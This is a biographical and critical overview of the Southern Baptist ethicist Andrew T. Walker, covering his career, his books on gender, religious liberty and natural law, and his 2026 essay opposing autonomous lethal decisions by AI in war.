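# Andrew T. Walker: Career, Books and Writing on Artificial Intelligence

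## What posts has Andrew T. Walker held?

Andrew T. Walker is an American Southern Baptist ethicist. Since 1 August 2026 he has been dean of the School of Theology at the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary (Southern Seminary) in Louisville, Kentucky, where he is also professor of Christian ethics and public theology. Public theology applies Christian doctrine to law, politics and common life. Before teaching it, Walker worked in the field for years as a lobbyist and policy analyst.

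The seminary belongs to the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, whose self-governing churches fund shared seminaries and agencies. The SBC had 12.3 million members in mid-2026, down from a peak of 16.3 million in 2006, according to the news report *SBC tries to move on from abuse crisis, will debate women pastors*. Walker has spent his career in SBC institutions and conservative policy organisations, often in both at once.

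When the seminary formally installed Walker as dean on 15 September 2026, he also led its Carl F. H. Henry Institute for Evangelical Engagement, according to The Christian Post's *Andrew Walker installed as dean of SBTS School of Theology* (2026). Outside the seminary, he was a fellow at the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C., and a research fellow at the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the SBC's agency for moral questions and public policy. He was also managing editor of WORLD Opinions, the commentary section of the Christian news organisation WORLD.

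Walker is now a dean and professor, according to WORLD magazine's *Andrew T. Walker*, but many biographies predate the summer of 2026 and give his earlier titles. An older Southern Seminary profile, *Andrew T. Walker*, and ERLC's *Andrew Walker* list him as associate dean and associate professor. Southern Seminary reported that the trustees promoted him to full professor in spring 2026, though Ellsworth (2026), in *Walker to address Union graduates at May 2 commencement*, still called him associate professor at the end of April.

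### Education

Walker comes from Jacksonville, Illinois. He earned a BA in religious studies from Southwest Baptist University in Missouri in 2008 and arrived at Southern Seminary the same year, as Southern Seminary (2019) reported when it hired him. He finished the Master of Divinity, the usual degree for future pastors, in 2010, followed by a Master of Theology in ethics. He was still working on the second degree in early 2013, when Darling (2013), in *Andrew Walker on His Move to Heritage, Marriage and Family*, described his focus as political ethics and church-state relations.

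Walker received his doctorate, also in Christian ethics, in 2018. His supervisor was the theologian Russell Moore, who had guided his master's work and was by then also his employer at the ERLC. So Walker did most of his graduate study while holding policy jobs that dealt with the same subject.

In *Religious Liberty in Contemporary Evangelical Social Ethics*, Walker (2018) argued that evangelicals had left religious liberty almost entirely to political and legal philosophers and had no systematic account of it from their own doctrine. He set out to base one on the kingdom of God (the doctrine of how history ends), the image of God (the doctrine of what human beings are) and the mission of God (the doctrine of salvation). He derives human dignity and responsibility from the image of God, the teaching in Genesis 1 that God made human beings in his own likeness. In the last chapter, he questioned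 whether rival secular ideologies could support religious liberty as a matter of principle.

### Kentucky and the Heritage Foundation

Walker began his policy career at the Family Foundation of Kentucky, where he was a policy analyst and lobbyist. He remained committed to most of the causes he worked on there, which Darling described as education policy, opposition to casino gambling, and the defence of marriage, life and religious liberty.

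In November 2012 Walker moved to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, as an analyst in its DeVos Center for Religion and Civil Society. He wrote about marriage, family and religious liberty. Baptist Press reported that the *New York Times* featured him as one of the "undaunted" young conservatives who defended marriage as the union of a man and a woman. The magazine of the evangelical group Focus on the Family profiled him with his Heritage colleague Ryan T. Anderson, who later brought him to EPPC. Walker left Heritage after about nine months.

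### The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, 2013–2019

Moore became president of the ERLC in 2013 and hired Walker, then 28, as director of policy studies from 1 August. The agency has offices in Nashville and Washington. Its staff advise churches on moral questions and represent Southern Baptist views to government and the public. Walker's job was mainly to serve the churches, and he was to coordinate strategies for equipping them to deal with moral and policy concerns. In the ERLC announcement, he said that Christians had to do more than stand in history's way shouting "Stop!", as the conservative writer William F. Buckley had put it. They also had to shout "Come!"

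Much of his early work there concerned marriage. In June 2015, with the Supreme Court about to decide whether states must recognise same-sex marriages, Walker and the theologian Denny Burk wrote a resolution for the SBC's annual meeting in Columbus, Ohio. The messengers (delegates sent by churches) adopted it. Burk (2015) printed the whole text in *The Southern Baptist Convention passes resolution on gay marriage*. The messengers called on the Court to uphold citizens' right to define marriage as exclusively the union of one man and one woman, and declared that no governing institution has authority to override God's definition. They also asked that the law protect the religious liberty of people who hold that view, and pledged love and respect towards those who do not.

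Some of the resolution's clauses cited Genesis, Matthew and the SBC's own statement of faith, and one drew on Romans to claim that God ordains government to promote the public good. Other clauses argued separately, without citing scripture, that marriage is by nature a public institution, that it unites man and woman in the common task of having children, and that the public good requires defining and defending it.

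The Court ruled the other way on 26 June 2015, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. The same day, Moore published a joint protest by evangelical leaders, *Here We Stand: An Evangelical Declaration on Marriage*. Walker signed it as director of policy studies, according to the list of signatories in Christianity Today's *Here We Stand*. The signatories wrote that the state had not created the family and should not try to remake it. They conceded that evangelicals had too often failed to live up to their own ideal of marriage. They also affirmed, in the summary that ERLC (2015) published, that all people, "including LGBT persons", bear the image of God and deserve dignity and respect. The same account of creation was the basis for both their objection to the ruling and the limit they set on how Christians should treat the people who welcomed it.

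Sometime after the 2015 declaration, Walker became director of research and senior fellow in Christian ethics. He held that title by 11 October 2018, when he told Christian families at the ERLC's annual conference in Grapevine, Texas, not to forsake relatives who identify as LGBT, according to The Christian Post's *Christian Parents Must Not Abandon Their LGBT Children, Says ERLC's Andrew Walker*. He had published a prize-winning book on transgender identity in 2017, and Christianity Today's *ERLC Shifts Staff as Three Longtime Leaders Move On* (2020) described him as having become a major Christian spokesman on new ethical issues during these years.

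The agency was in some trouble with its denomination. Moore had criticised both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump during the 2016 presidential campaign, and in 2017 the SBC's Executive Committee looked into reports that churches were withholding money in protest. It found little or no effect. The committee set up a second inquiry into the ERLC in February 2020. Walker had left more than three months earlier, and two other senior figures were about to leave. The ERLC told Christianity Today that the departures had nothing to do with the criticism. The dates support that in Walker's case, since the seminary had hired him in May 2019.

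### The move to Southern Seminary

On 29 May 2019 Southern Seminary announced Walker as assistant professor of Christian ethics and apologetics (the reasoned defence of the faith). He was initially to keep his ERLC job. In October the seminary's president, R. Albert Mohler Jr., told the trustees that Walker would instead be associate professor, associate dean of the School of Theology and director of the Henry Institute, according to Southern Seminary's *Andrew Walker announced as associate dean of the School of Theology* (2019). Walker left the ERLC's full-time staff on 31 October, after about six years, and took up the new posts the next day. He stayed on at the ERLC as a part-time research fellow.

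The Henry Institute is a faculty centre that the seminary founded in 1998 to apply evangelical theology to the church and the wider culture. It is named after Carl F. H. Henry, a Baptist theologian and the founding editor of *Christianity Today*, who influenced Mohler's theology. Henry published more than 30 books over a 60-year career, the largest of which was the six-volume *God, Revelation, and Authority* (1976–1983). The directorship suited Walker's background, since the institute exists for the kind of public argument he had been making in Nashville and Washington. The Alabama Baptist's *Two deans named at Southern Seminary* reported that Moore ran the institute before he became a dean at the seminary. Walker later made the same move.

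Walker explained why he prefers the classroom to a think tank in an August 2026 interview with Hearne (2026), in *Sound Theology, Faithful Ethics*. He said that someone in a think tank is "writing for everyone and no one", with no natural constituency and no good way to measure what the work achieves. He called teaching seminary students a force multiplier because they go on to lead congregations. If one student takes a class on abortion and then teaches the material to a church of a hundred people, he reckoned, the idea has reached a hundred times as many people.

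The calculation is generous because it assumes that the student teaches the lesson and that the congregation takes it in. Walker was also speaking to the seminary's own news service, shortly after becoming dean. But his preference makes sense for a Southern Baptist. The SBC's churches govern themselves, so no bishop or central office can impose a position on abortion or marriage. Someone who trains pastors can influence what they preach more directly than someone who writes policy papers.

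### EPPC and WORLD Opinions

Walker returned to think-tank work in February 2021, fifteen months after starting full-time at the seminary, when he became a fellow in EPPC's Evangelicals in Civic Life programme. Ryan Anderson, his former Heritage colleague, had become EPPC's president on the first of that month, and Walker thanked him for the invitation in the announcement by EPPC (2021). His title there is now fellow in Christian political thought. He kept his seminary posts throughout.

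EPPC brings together Catholic, Jewish and Protestant scholars, so it suits someone interested in natural law, the view that people of any faith or none can know basic moral truths by reasoning from human nature. Robert P. George, a Catholic legal philosopher at Princeton, welcomed Walker to EPPC as a leader in reviving that tradition among American Protestant intellectuals. George was hardly a neutral judge, since Walker has called him his "greatest living intellectual hero", as Publishers Weekly's *An Evangelical Encounter with Robert P. George* (2022) reported, and has since brought out a book about his thought. Carl Trueman, a Protestant historian, more mildly described Walker in the announcement as an important voice in the growing number of Protestants interested in natural law.

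Walker was the founding managing editor of WORLD Opinions, according to *Southern Seminary Announces Leadership Transition in the School of Theology* (Percy, 2025), and he also writes for it, which gave him a more regular outlet. His columns range well beyond marriage. He has defended Bible reading in Texas schools, asked whether gene editing could lead to a genetic caste system, and attacked people on the right who defend racial separatism in the language of natural law. In another column, he told evangelicals that they do not need a "historically worrisome" merger of church and state to reach their goals. That warning is consistent with his dissertation on religious liberty, though he also firmly believes that the law should follow Christian moral teaching on marriage.

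### The 2025 resolutions committee

In June 2025, Walker chaired the SBC's Committee on Resolutions at the request of the SBC's president, Clint Pressley. Walker (2025) admitted that he hesitated because resolutions easily start quarrels. The committee decides which proposals go before the annual meeting, where the messengers vote on them. A resolution states the opinion of the messengers at that meeting and does not bind any church.

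Walker's committee brought eight resolutions to the floor in Dallas and declined 34 others, Baptist Standard's *SBC affirms resolution on gender, marriage and family* (2025) reported. Some people whose proposals were declined tried to suspend the rules to have them heard, but all of them failed. The messengers adopted all eight resolutions, with one amendment that the committee accepted as friendly, according to The Baptist Paper's *SBC affirms resolution on gender, marriage and family* (2025). The subjects included pornography, chemical abortion pills, international religious freedom and online sports betting. Walker had earlier lobbied against another form of gambling, casinos, in Kentucky.

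The resolution on gender, marriage and family drew the most outside attention, and the messengers did not debate it. In it they called for overturning *Obergefell* and, as The Baptist Courier's *Resolutions Include Moral Clarity, Sports Betting, Banning Pornography* (2025) reported, for completely and permanently defunding the abortion provider Planned Parenthood. They also told legislators that they have a duty to pass laws reflecting "the truth of creation and natural law", as quoted in NewsNation's *Southern Baptists overwhelmingly call for a ban on gay marriage* (2025).

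The 2025 resolution is more ambitious than the one Walker wrote with Burk in 2015. The messengers in 2015 were defending a legal definition of marriage that many states still had, and they asked the Court to leave the matter to citizens. Ten years later, they called for the reversal of a settled ruling and for laws affirming marriage between one man and one woman. The appeal to nature, which was implicit in the 2015 clauses about children and the public good, appeared under its philosophical name in 2025.

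At a news conference, Walker said the vote showed that Southern Baptists were not going along with the wide acceptance of same-sex marriage, but he acknowledged that any rollback would have to come in stages, The Independent (2025) reported. Overturning *Obergefell* would be one such step, though NewsNation pointed out that it would not by itself ban same-sex marriage anywhere.

### The deanship

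Four months later, at a trustees' meeting in October 2025, Mohler announced that Walker would succeed Hershael York, who had been dean since 2018 and was returning to teaching. Walker became the twelfth dean of the school, which dates from 1859. Mohler also introduced the seminary's policy on artificial intelligence at the meeting.

According to Percy's report of the announcement, Walker's first priority was doctrine. He promised fidelity to the Abstract of Principles and the Baptist Faith and Message (2000), the two confessions of faith that govern teaching at the seminary. He also promised scholarship aimed at forming pastors and practical support for the faculty's teaching and research. Walker, a specialist in ethics chosen to lead a theology faculty, regards ethics as dependent on theology. He told Hearne that theology should be the dog and ethics the tail, but that too often the tail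 wags the dog.

He also thinks the job matters beyond Louisville because the SBC's direction influences Protestantism and evangelicalism at large, so he believes the seminary that trains its pastors has to be "locked down doctrinally, morally, ethically". He said a seminary is never more than a generation, and perhaps only one hire, away from theological drift.

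## What do Walker's books argue?

Walker's three main books are about gender identity, religious liberty and natural law. In all of them he starts from the belief that God gave the world a moral order that people can discover but not revise. The books differ in how much of that order he expects people to see without the Bible. He bases the book on gender almost entirely on scripture, while the one on natural law is about what anyone can work out by reason.

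In an earlier book, *Marriage Is* (2015), Walker and his co-author Eric Teetsel presented marriage as good for society as well as for the couple. Southern Seminary's list of Walker's books includes it but not another title, *Prodigal Culture*. The list ends in 2024, so *Prodigal Culture* may or may not have come out since.

### God and the Transgender Debate

Walker was director of policy studies at the ERLC when he wrote *God and the Transgender Debate* (2017). In the opening chapter, he told readers that the book was not a medical or psychological study and asked them to be open to the assumption that the Bible is God's word. He began with the conduct of Jesus, who, he wrote, disagreed with people without ever mocking or shunning them. Walker also welcomed one result of changing attitudes in the West, that people in distress about their gender could talk about it without everyone thinking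 they were freaks. Mohler was more combative in the foreword, where he compared the challenge that the sexual revolution poses to the church with the doctrinal crises of the early church and the Reformation.

According to a detailed reader review on LibraryThing, Walker starts his argument with authority, asking who has the right to say how a person should live, who knows best, and whom a person can trust. He thinks most people in the modern West would answer all three questions by naming themselves. His own answer is God, because a creator has authority over what he made and knows what is good for it.

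Walker next draws on Genesis, arguing that because God made human beings in his image as male and female, the sexed body is part of what God intended a person to be. He holds that men and women are not interchangeable and that God made them for each other. In the words of a critical blog post, Bread Wine and Glitter's *Review of "God and the Transgender Debate"* (2017), Walker believes that sex and gender are "coextensive". On this view, gender is not a separate fact that could conflict with a person's body.

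Walker explains why some people feel otherwise through the fall, the doctrine that human disobedience to God damaged all of creation, including human desires. He accepts that people with gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between their body and their sense of gender) are not pretending, and he calls their experiences "authentic experiences". But in his view everyone has fallen desires, so the sincerity of a desire cannot show that acting on it is right. He believes that someone who lives as the other sex is seeking peace by breaking a limit God set, and that longing for peace does not show it can be found that way. Bread Wine and Glitter summarizes him as judging transgender experience illusory, which fits his view of the identity but not of the distress.

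Walker takes the distress of gender dysphoria seriously, and he asks churches to love and support people who have it without agreeing that they should transition. He asks even more of those people themselves, and he titled one chapter "No Easy Paths". Christianity Today (2018) estimated that a church of 200 probably includes at least one person with dysphoria, since transgender people make up about 0.5 per cent of the population. The estimate assumes that transgender people are as common in churches as elsewhere, but it gives pastors reason to think they may face the question in practice.

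For the 2022 expanded edition, Walker added a section on pronouns and a chapter challenging some claims of transgender activists, according to Goodreads. By then, new laws on gender were affecting schools, jobs and public funding. The additions brought the book closer to politics than it had been in 2017, when Walker told readers it was not a political manifesto.

Hostile reviewers disputed Walker's premises as well as his conclusions, as Canyonwalker Connections does in its very long review, *God and the Transgender Debate*. His argument is probably weakest in the step from creation to the fall. A Christian who affirms transgender identity can agree that God made human beings, that bodies matter and that the fall damaged everything, and still disagree with Walker about where the damage lies. He assumes that the body shows what God intended and that the person's sense of gender has gone astray,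 but the fall harmed bodies too. Walker dedicated the book to two people who follow Christ "in broken bodies", and Christians do not usually think that a surgeon who repairs a baby's heart is defying the creator, which raises the question of why transition should not also count as treatment.

Walker justifies treating sex differently from a heart defect by citing Genesis, where God creates humanity as male and female. His argument depends on reading the verse as a rule for every individual, but affirming Christians can read it as a description of humanity's general pattern.

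Walker's argument is also open to a medical objection. Researchers can study whether people feel better after transition, and Walker cannot settle that question in a book that leaves medicine aside. Strictly, he does not need to, because he would think transition wrong even if it relieved distress. But then he is asking people to accept serious hardship out of obedience, and he cannot assume that they will be happier for it.

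### Liberty for All

Walker had moved to Southern Seminary by the time his next main book appeared. Its full subtitle is *Defending Everyone's Religious Freedom in a Pluralistic Age*, but the heading of a review by Anderson in *Liberty For All* omits the word "Religious".

*Liberty for All* (Walker, 2021) keeps the three-part structure of Walker's dissertation and repeats his complaint that Christians have no systematic doctrine of religious liberty. He defines religious liberty as the principle that everyone, whatever their religion, is equally free to believe or not to believe, and to live out what they think they owe to God, alone or with others. Neither government penalties nor "social harassment" should stand in their way. Including social harassment makes the definition unusually broad, since it covers neighbours and employers as well as the state.

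Walker compares religious liberty to a three-legged stool, with the kingdom of God as one leg. In Christian teaching, Christ has begun his reign but will complete it only when he returns, and only he may judge consciences. A government that punishes false belief therefore claims Christ's authority. Law & Liberty's *Does God Want Religious Liberty?*, a sympathetic but critical review, quotes Walker calling such a government "demonic". He wants what he calls "Christian secularism", in which the state looks after earthly affairs and leaves eternal ones to the church.

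The second part of Walker's argument is the image of God. He takes it to mean that human beings are moral agents because God is a moral agent, and that they can respond to him only if they are free to use their reason and conscience. According to Reading Religion, he concludes from this that religious liberty is an inalienable right. The third part is the church's mission. Christianity spreads when people come to believe it, which force cannot achieve, and Walker expects Christian arguments to do well in open competition and to improve by meeting opposition.

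Suppose a town council refuses to let Muslims build a mosque on a site where it would allow a church. A Baptist who agrees with Walker thinks Islam is wrong about Jesus and hopes to persuade his Muslim neighbours. On Walker's view, he should still side with them against the council, because it has no authority from God to rule on whether Islam is true. The Muslims are using the reason and conscience God gave them, and the freedom Walker describes includes worshipping together, which people need buildings to do. The council's refusal also wouldn't make anyone a Christian. The council could still apply the same traffic and fire safety rules to the mosque that it applies to churches.

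Baptists have long reasoned this way. Thomas Helwys, an early English Baptist, argued in 1612 that the king had no right to punish Muslims, Jews or heretics for their beliefs. Providence (2021) praised Walker for supplying the theological depth that Helwys may have lacked, though its reviewer thought Walker still needed to connect his ideas.

Law & Liberty's reviewer accepts that religious liberty is consistent with Christian teaching but denies that Christian teaching requires it. In the Old Testament, God told the Israelites to keep apart from people of other religions and never rebuked them for restricting worship. The first commandment, which Walker reads as a warning to governments not to play God, looks more like a plain ban on worshipping other gods. Walker's kingdom argument suggests an answer, because it concerns the time between Christ's first coming and his return, not the earlier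 time of ancient Israel. But he would have to show that God's rules for governments changed with Christ's first coming, and how.

The reviewer also finds a problem with Walker's treatment of harm. Walker allows governments to intervene when someone's way of living harms that person or society. Without some exception of this kind, he would have to tolerate child sacrifice. But officials who want to restrict Christian teaching on sexuality say it does harm, so the exception could override the general rule against intervention unless Walker specifies which harms count.

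### The argument with Christian nationalists

Some Christians reject religious neutrality because they want the state to favour Christianity. According to Law & Liberty's reviewer, they reason that if false belief leads people to damnation, no earthly benefit of religious liberty could outweigh that. Arguments from uncertainty or mutual advantage cannot persuade someone who believes this, so the reviewer values Walker's attempt to answer these Christians on religious grounds.

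Walker has also used history to argue against Christian nationalism. In a series of tweets that ChurchLeaders reported in *Examples of Christian Nationalism Are the 'Greatest Argument' Against It*, he pointed to the Protestant state churches of England, Denmark, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and said all five countries are now secular and progressive. (Sweden's church actually separated from the state in 2000.) He wants families and churches to build a Christian culture voluntarily. He thinks that when government tries to build one, people become Christians in name only.

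Daniel Strand, an ethics professor, replied that Walker was assuming established churches caused the decline. Will Grapperhaus, a Baptist pastor in Alabama, said today's Christian nationalists are not asking for an official church. According to ChurchLeaders, Walker told another critic that he was objecting to particular arrangements between church and state whose results he did not want repeated, and was not calling the Christian West a failure.

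Strand has a point, because the SBC has never had state support and has still lost about a quarter of its members since 2006. Walker's examples are good evidence that state support does not keep a country Christian, but much weaker evidence that it drives people away.

Walker took up established churches again in a March 2026 column, which an essay excerpted in One Eternal Day's *For nonestablishment* (2026) appears to quote. In the quoted passage, Walker calls the historical record "unbeaten" in showing that nationalised Christianity corrupts true religion. The essay's writer, a social scientist, agrees and adds that American religion has gained more from having no established church than it could have from having one.

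The dispute has since drawn in Mohler, who leads Walker's seminary. In a debate on Christian nationalism in Moscow, Idaho, he set out what officeholders should publicly acknowledge about the nation's commitments. Richard Land, a former head of the ERLC, publicly challenged him (Wingfield, 2026, *Richard Land says Mohler's views defy Baptist principles*). Mohler then changed his position slightly, according to Wingfield (2026), in *Mohler answers Land's critique on Christian nationalism*. This was in September 2026, the month the seminary installed Walker as dean.

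But Walker does not want the state to be neutral about morality. In an April 2025 column, *A maturing political conscience*, Walker (2025) wrote that evangelicals were growing less interested in ruling and more interested in preserving the "moral architecture" of a just society. Two months later, his resolutions committee asked legislators for laws that reflect creation and natural law. This raises the question of how he can keep the government out of religion and still ask it to enforce a view of marriage that Christians hold. Law & Liberty's reviewer raises a similar problem, asking why a state may enforce the commandment against murder but not the one against idolatry.

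Walker uses natural law to decide what the state may legislate on. In *Liberty for All*, quoted by CBMW (2021), the Council on Biblical Manhood and Womanhood, he defines it as moral principles, "governed by reason and attested to in nature", that everyone must obey, Christian or not. People can know without a Bible that murder is wrong, but they cannot learn from nature that God is a Trinity. The state may therefore legislate on murder but not on the Trinity. Walker thinks marriage also falls under natural law, so the state may legislate on it too. Someone who regards his view of marriage as religious doctrine will think he is imposing his faith, and the disagreement is then about how much reason can show.

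### Faithful Reason

*Faithful Reason* (2024), Walker's longest answer to that question, begins with everyday cases. During a snowstorm in Tennessee, he saw a road sign telling drivers to slow down and arrive alive. Drivers needed no explanation because they already knew that life is good in itself, and from this they could see that they ought to drive carefully. Walker argues that moral reasoning in general works this way. People recognise something as good, and the good gives them a rule for how to act.

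Walker calls such goods "non-instrumental", meaning that people want them for their own sake. His other examples, from an afternoon at the pool with his family, include friendship, rest, knowledge from a book and play with his daughters. In his view, nobody has to prove that these are worth having. Together they make up a flourishing human life, and he thinks God designed human nature that way.

Walker responds to Protestants who might ask why Christians need any of this when they have the Bible. He argues that God's commands have reasons, and that believers who understand the reasons hold their convictions more confidently and explain them better. The historian Carl Trueman adds in the foreword that a young person who asks why homosexuality is wrong may accept a Bible verse and still wonder whether God simply wants gay people to be miserable. He also lists questions that no single verse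 covers, such as stem cell research, IVF and surrogacy.

Walker treats scripture as the governing authority. Without revelation, he writes, human knowledge of the good would be "incomplete, speculative, and provisional". He argues that people can enjoy real goods without knowing Christ, but will not understand the ultimate purpose of those goods.

#### Does sin ruin moral reasoning?

Trueman says that Protestants gave up natural law in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, under the influence of certain German and Dutch theologians. Many still distrust it because they believe sin has corrupted reason along with everything else. Walker agrees that fallen people are "terminally prone" to misuse their minds, but he thinks they keep some knowledge of right and wrong, even when they disobey it. They make more mistakes as they move from basic principles to detailed cases.

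Walker offers two examples as evidence. An athlete who cheats at the Olympics has a troubled conscience because he knows he is breaking a standard of fair play. And people who defend the Holocaust would not want their own children murdered, which Walker takes as a sign that they retain some moral knowledge. The second example is weaker, since a man can want his children to live simply because they are his, without knowing that murder is wrong.

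The larger difficulty is questions on which people sincerely disagree. Walker's main example is Oprah Winfrey's 2021 television interview with the actor Elliot Page, a transgender man. Winfrey said that everyone wants to be accepted and loved, and to live in health and safety as their authentic selves. Walker agrees that everyone has this longing, but he objects that Winfrey leaves each person to decide what would satisfy it. He argues that the body has a nature that limits what can make a person whole.

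Walker reaches the same conclusion as in 2017, but by a different argument. Someone who supports Page can appeal to the same goods of health and wholeness, and say that Page reached them through transition. Walker's only evidence against this is his impression that Page looked troubled in one broadcast interview. He is also much harsher about Page than he was about transgender people in the opening chapter of the earlier book.

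Walker concedes that natural law "may not convince the hardened skeptic" and says he is writing largely to strengthen Christians. He recalls speaking about gender at a Christian school in Florida, mainly to give young believers confidence. That is a sensible goal for someone who trains pastors, but it helps him less in politics, where he wants laws that also bind the people his arguments have failed to persuade.

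In a review of *Faithful Reason*, Parker agrees with Walker that reason and scripture do not conflict, but worries that Walker dwells on the need for natural law so much that a careless reader could conclude that the Bible is insufficient. He also finds it hard at times to tell natural law apart from Christian ethics as a whole. Walker means to distinguish them, since Christian ethics includes the gospel and what only scripture reveals, but Parker wants him to make the distinction more prominent.

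#### The debt to Robert P. George

Much of the book's vocabulary comes from a group of mainly Catholic philosophers that includes George, John Finnis and the late Germain Grisez. They hold that people grasp certain basic goods directly, without deducing them from facts about biology. Walker follows them in saying that the first principles of morality have no prior proof, and he sums up the aim of his approach with a passage from Grisez.

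George's influence on Walker began earlier. George wrote the foreword to *Liberty for All* and endorsed both of the other books. According to Southern Seminary, Walker has also studied through the James Madison Program at Princeton, which George founded.

In 2023 Walker published *Social Conservatism for the Common Good*, a volume he edited to introduce George to evangelicals. Publishers Weekly reported that he and 13 other evangelical scholars applied George's approach to abortion, human rights, marriage and religious freedom. One of them, J. Daryl Charles, argued that the approach can get believers to "first base" with people who do not accept the Bible. Walker insisted that for him the Bible must lead any argument. In the dialogue that ends the book, George saw no conflict, saying that faith clarifies what reason can discover and reason helps people understand what God has revealed.

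The two men agree on a great deal, but in *Faithful Reason* Walker adds that all the ordinary goods point towards Christ, the final purpose of human life. He calls this version of natural law "Christotelic", from the Greek *telos*, meaning end or purpose. He hopes it will reassure Protestants who suspect that natural law leaves Jesus out.

None of the three main books has a chapter on technology. In the second half of *Faithful Reason*, Walker applies natural law to topics under the headings of life, relations and order; these include when someone may give up or take a life. But he intends readers to apply the method to "an ever-expanding number of issues" that the Bible does not address explicitly.

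## How did Walker come to write about AI, and what has he said?

Walker has written little about AI. His one substantial essay on it, *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (National Review, 2026), is under a thousand words and covers only whether a machine may decide to kill someone. But the institutions he worked for addressed AI years earlier, and some of the essay's language resembles theirs.

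### The 2019 evangelical statement

On 11 April 2019 the ERLC, where Walker was then director of research, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* at an event in Washington. Its 12 articles cover subjects including medicine, work, sex and war, and in each one the signers affirm some things and deny others. About 65 evangelical leaders endorsed it at first, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019).

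Walker promoted the statement, but it is unclear whether he signed it or wrote any of it. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) quoted him as saying that AI might be bringing about one of the "pivotal, paradigm-shifting moments of history", and that the statement would be an important signpost for evangelicals. *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* (Strode, 2019) reports that Jason Thacker, the ERLC's creative director, led the project. It names 19 of the nearly 70 signers, including Moore and Thacker but not Walker. Christianity Today mentioned ERLC leaders among the signers without saying which ones, so Walker may well have signed.

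The signers said that no technology can be a moral agent. They accepted that AI can inform people's moral decisions. But they denied that people can hand over responsibility for those decisions, because God will judge only human beings, for their own actions and those of the tools they create. The article on war, which ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands* (2025) reprints, applies this to weapons. The signers thought AI might save lives and protect non-combatants. They also required "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI conducts or substantially enables, and held human agents fully responsible for whatever the system does.

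This is less strict than the position Walker took in 2026. A review can happen after an attack, and an action that AI "conducts" could mean a machine carries it out while people supervise. David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that the statement was strong on theology but weaker on the practical problems of the newest technology. The article on war supports his criticism, since it doesn't specify how much a person has to do before a weapon fires.

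At the launch, Moore warned against the temptation "to outsource moral decisions to algorithms" and said that human beings "are not simply collections of data". Seven years later, Walker ended his essay by calling a lawful enemy "a person, not simply a dataset". Walker had studied and worked under Moore for years and may have been echoing him, though the resemblance could be a coincidence.

### AI at WORLD and the seminary

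After Walker left the ERLC's full-time staff, other Southern Baptists continued its work on AI. In a resolution adopted at the SBC's annual meeting in June 2023, the messengers asked leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate AI with great care, but they did not mention war.

WORLD Opinions ran columns on both sides of the subject while Walker was managing editor. In *Falling in love with AI?*, Brad Littlejohn, who is also a fellow at EPPC, wrote that a machine that never argues back is poor practice for living with another person, and that if enough people come to prefer AI companions, expectations of romance will change even for people who avoid them. Isaac Willour was much more enthusiastic in *A reflexive fear of AI doesn’t serve Christ*. He told Christians that God's command to exercise dominion over creation extends to AI, and gave Bible translation and the fight against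 child pornography as good uses. An opinion editor can publish columns he disagrees with, so neither column is evidence of Walker's own view.

Mohler, not Walker, introduced the seminary's AI policy, at the October 2025 trustees' meeting where he also named Walker as the next dean. Percy (2025) reported in *Southern Seminary Trustees Affirm Mission and Stewardship at Fall 2025 Meeting* that the passage Mohler read out commits the seminary's staff and students to the principle that "our intellectual work is our own product". Mohler called AI a moral issue and not simply a technological one. He was concerned with honest study by people training for ministry. Percy did not mention Walker having any part in writing the policy, but as dean Walker now leads a faculty that works under it.

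### The essay on transhumanism

A month after that meeting, Walker published *Humanity, Hope, and the Future* (Walker, 2025), apparently his first signed article to touch on AI. It compares Christian beliefs about human origins, purpose, suffering and death with those of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. It mentions AI only as one of their tools, alongside genetic engineering and brain implants.

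Walker argued that Christians and transhumanists disagree about what a person is. Christians believe that people have an immortal soul as well as a body, that human nature is fixed and that human dignity does not depend on ability. Transhumanists, in his account, generally think the mind is a product of the brain, which works like a biological computer. If so, people could copy or upgrade the mind. He named no transhumanists, so it is hard to tell whether any particular thinker holds all the views he describes.

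Walker wrote that transhumanists treat suffering as a technical problem to eliminate, whereas Christians believe that it can have redemptive value. This point matters most for his later essay, because someone who thinks this way will not assume that a machine improves things just by relieving a person of something painful. Walker did not mention war, but four months later he applied the same idea to killing.

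### The essay on war

Walker wrote *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* in March 2026, as the United States and Iran went to war. (EPPC's copy is dated 8 March, but its list of his articles says 15 March.) Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was insisting that the military not use its technology autonomously. The Pentagon had pressured the company and, according to Walker, was taking steps to part ways with it. He sided with Anthropic and said other AI companies should make the same demand.

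Their quarrel was partly about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human authorising each attack. Walker adapts a slogan from the American gun debate, "guns don't kill people; people do", to argue that soldiers, rather than AI, should kill enemies. He finds the slogan glib but thinks there is a real point in it about human agency.

He argues first from scripture. In Genesis 9:6 God says that whoever sheds human blood, "by man shall his blood be shed", because God made man in his own image. Walker concludes that human life has a unique moral weight and that only human beings, acting under just and lawful conditions, may take it. The verse is about punishing people who kill, and he extends it to war. Walker does not object to a soldier firing a guided missile, which relies on a lot of machinery, so "by man" must allow some distance between the person and the death.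 His argument about weapons depends on how much distance is allowed, which the verse does not specify.

Walker then draws on the just war tradition, the body of Christian and secular thought on when war is permissible and how armies may fight it. The tradition holds that even an enemy is a person who can answer for his actions. Walker argues that the soldier who kills bears responsibility and the enemy who dies bears culpability, and that this moral relationship gradually weakens once an algorithm makes the decision. He also believes that people who have to recognise their enemies as human will fight fewer wars, and with more restraint.

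Just war thinkers disagree about whether the enemy has to be culpable. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that the people an army attacks must deserve it because of some fault. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that ordinary soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill, even if one side's cause is unjust. A conscript may have had no real choice about fighting. But Walker could drop the claim about culpability without losing much, because a conscript, unlike a dataset, is still a person.

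Walker bases most of the essay's practical advice on a distinction between assistance and authorisation. He is happy for AI to identify legitimate targets, assess enemy patterns and put intelligence together faster than any soldier could. He calls the Pentagon's interest in speed and lethality "understandable" and accepts that milliseconds can matter in combat. But he sees a "tectonic moral shift" when AI moves from helping a soldier decide to deciding in his place, because that changes who is responsible for the shot.

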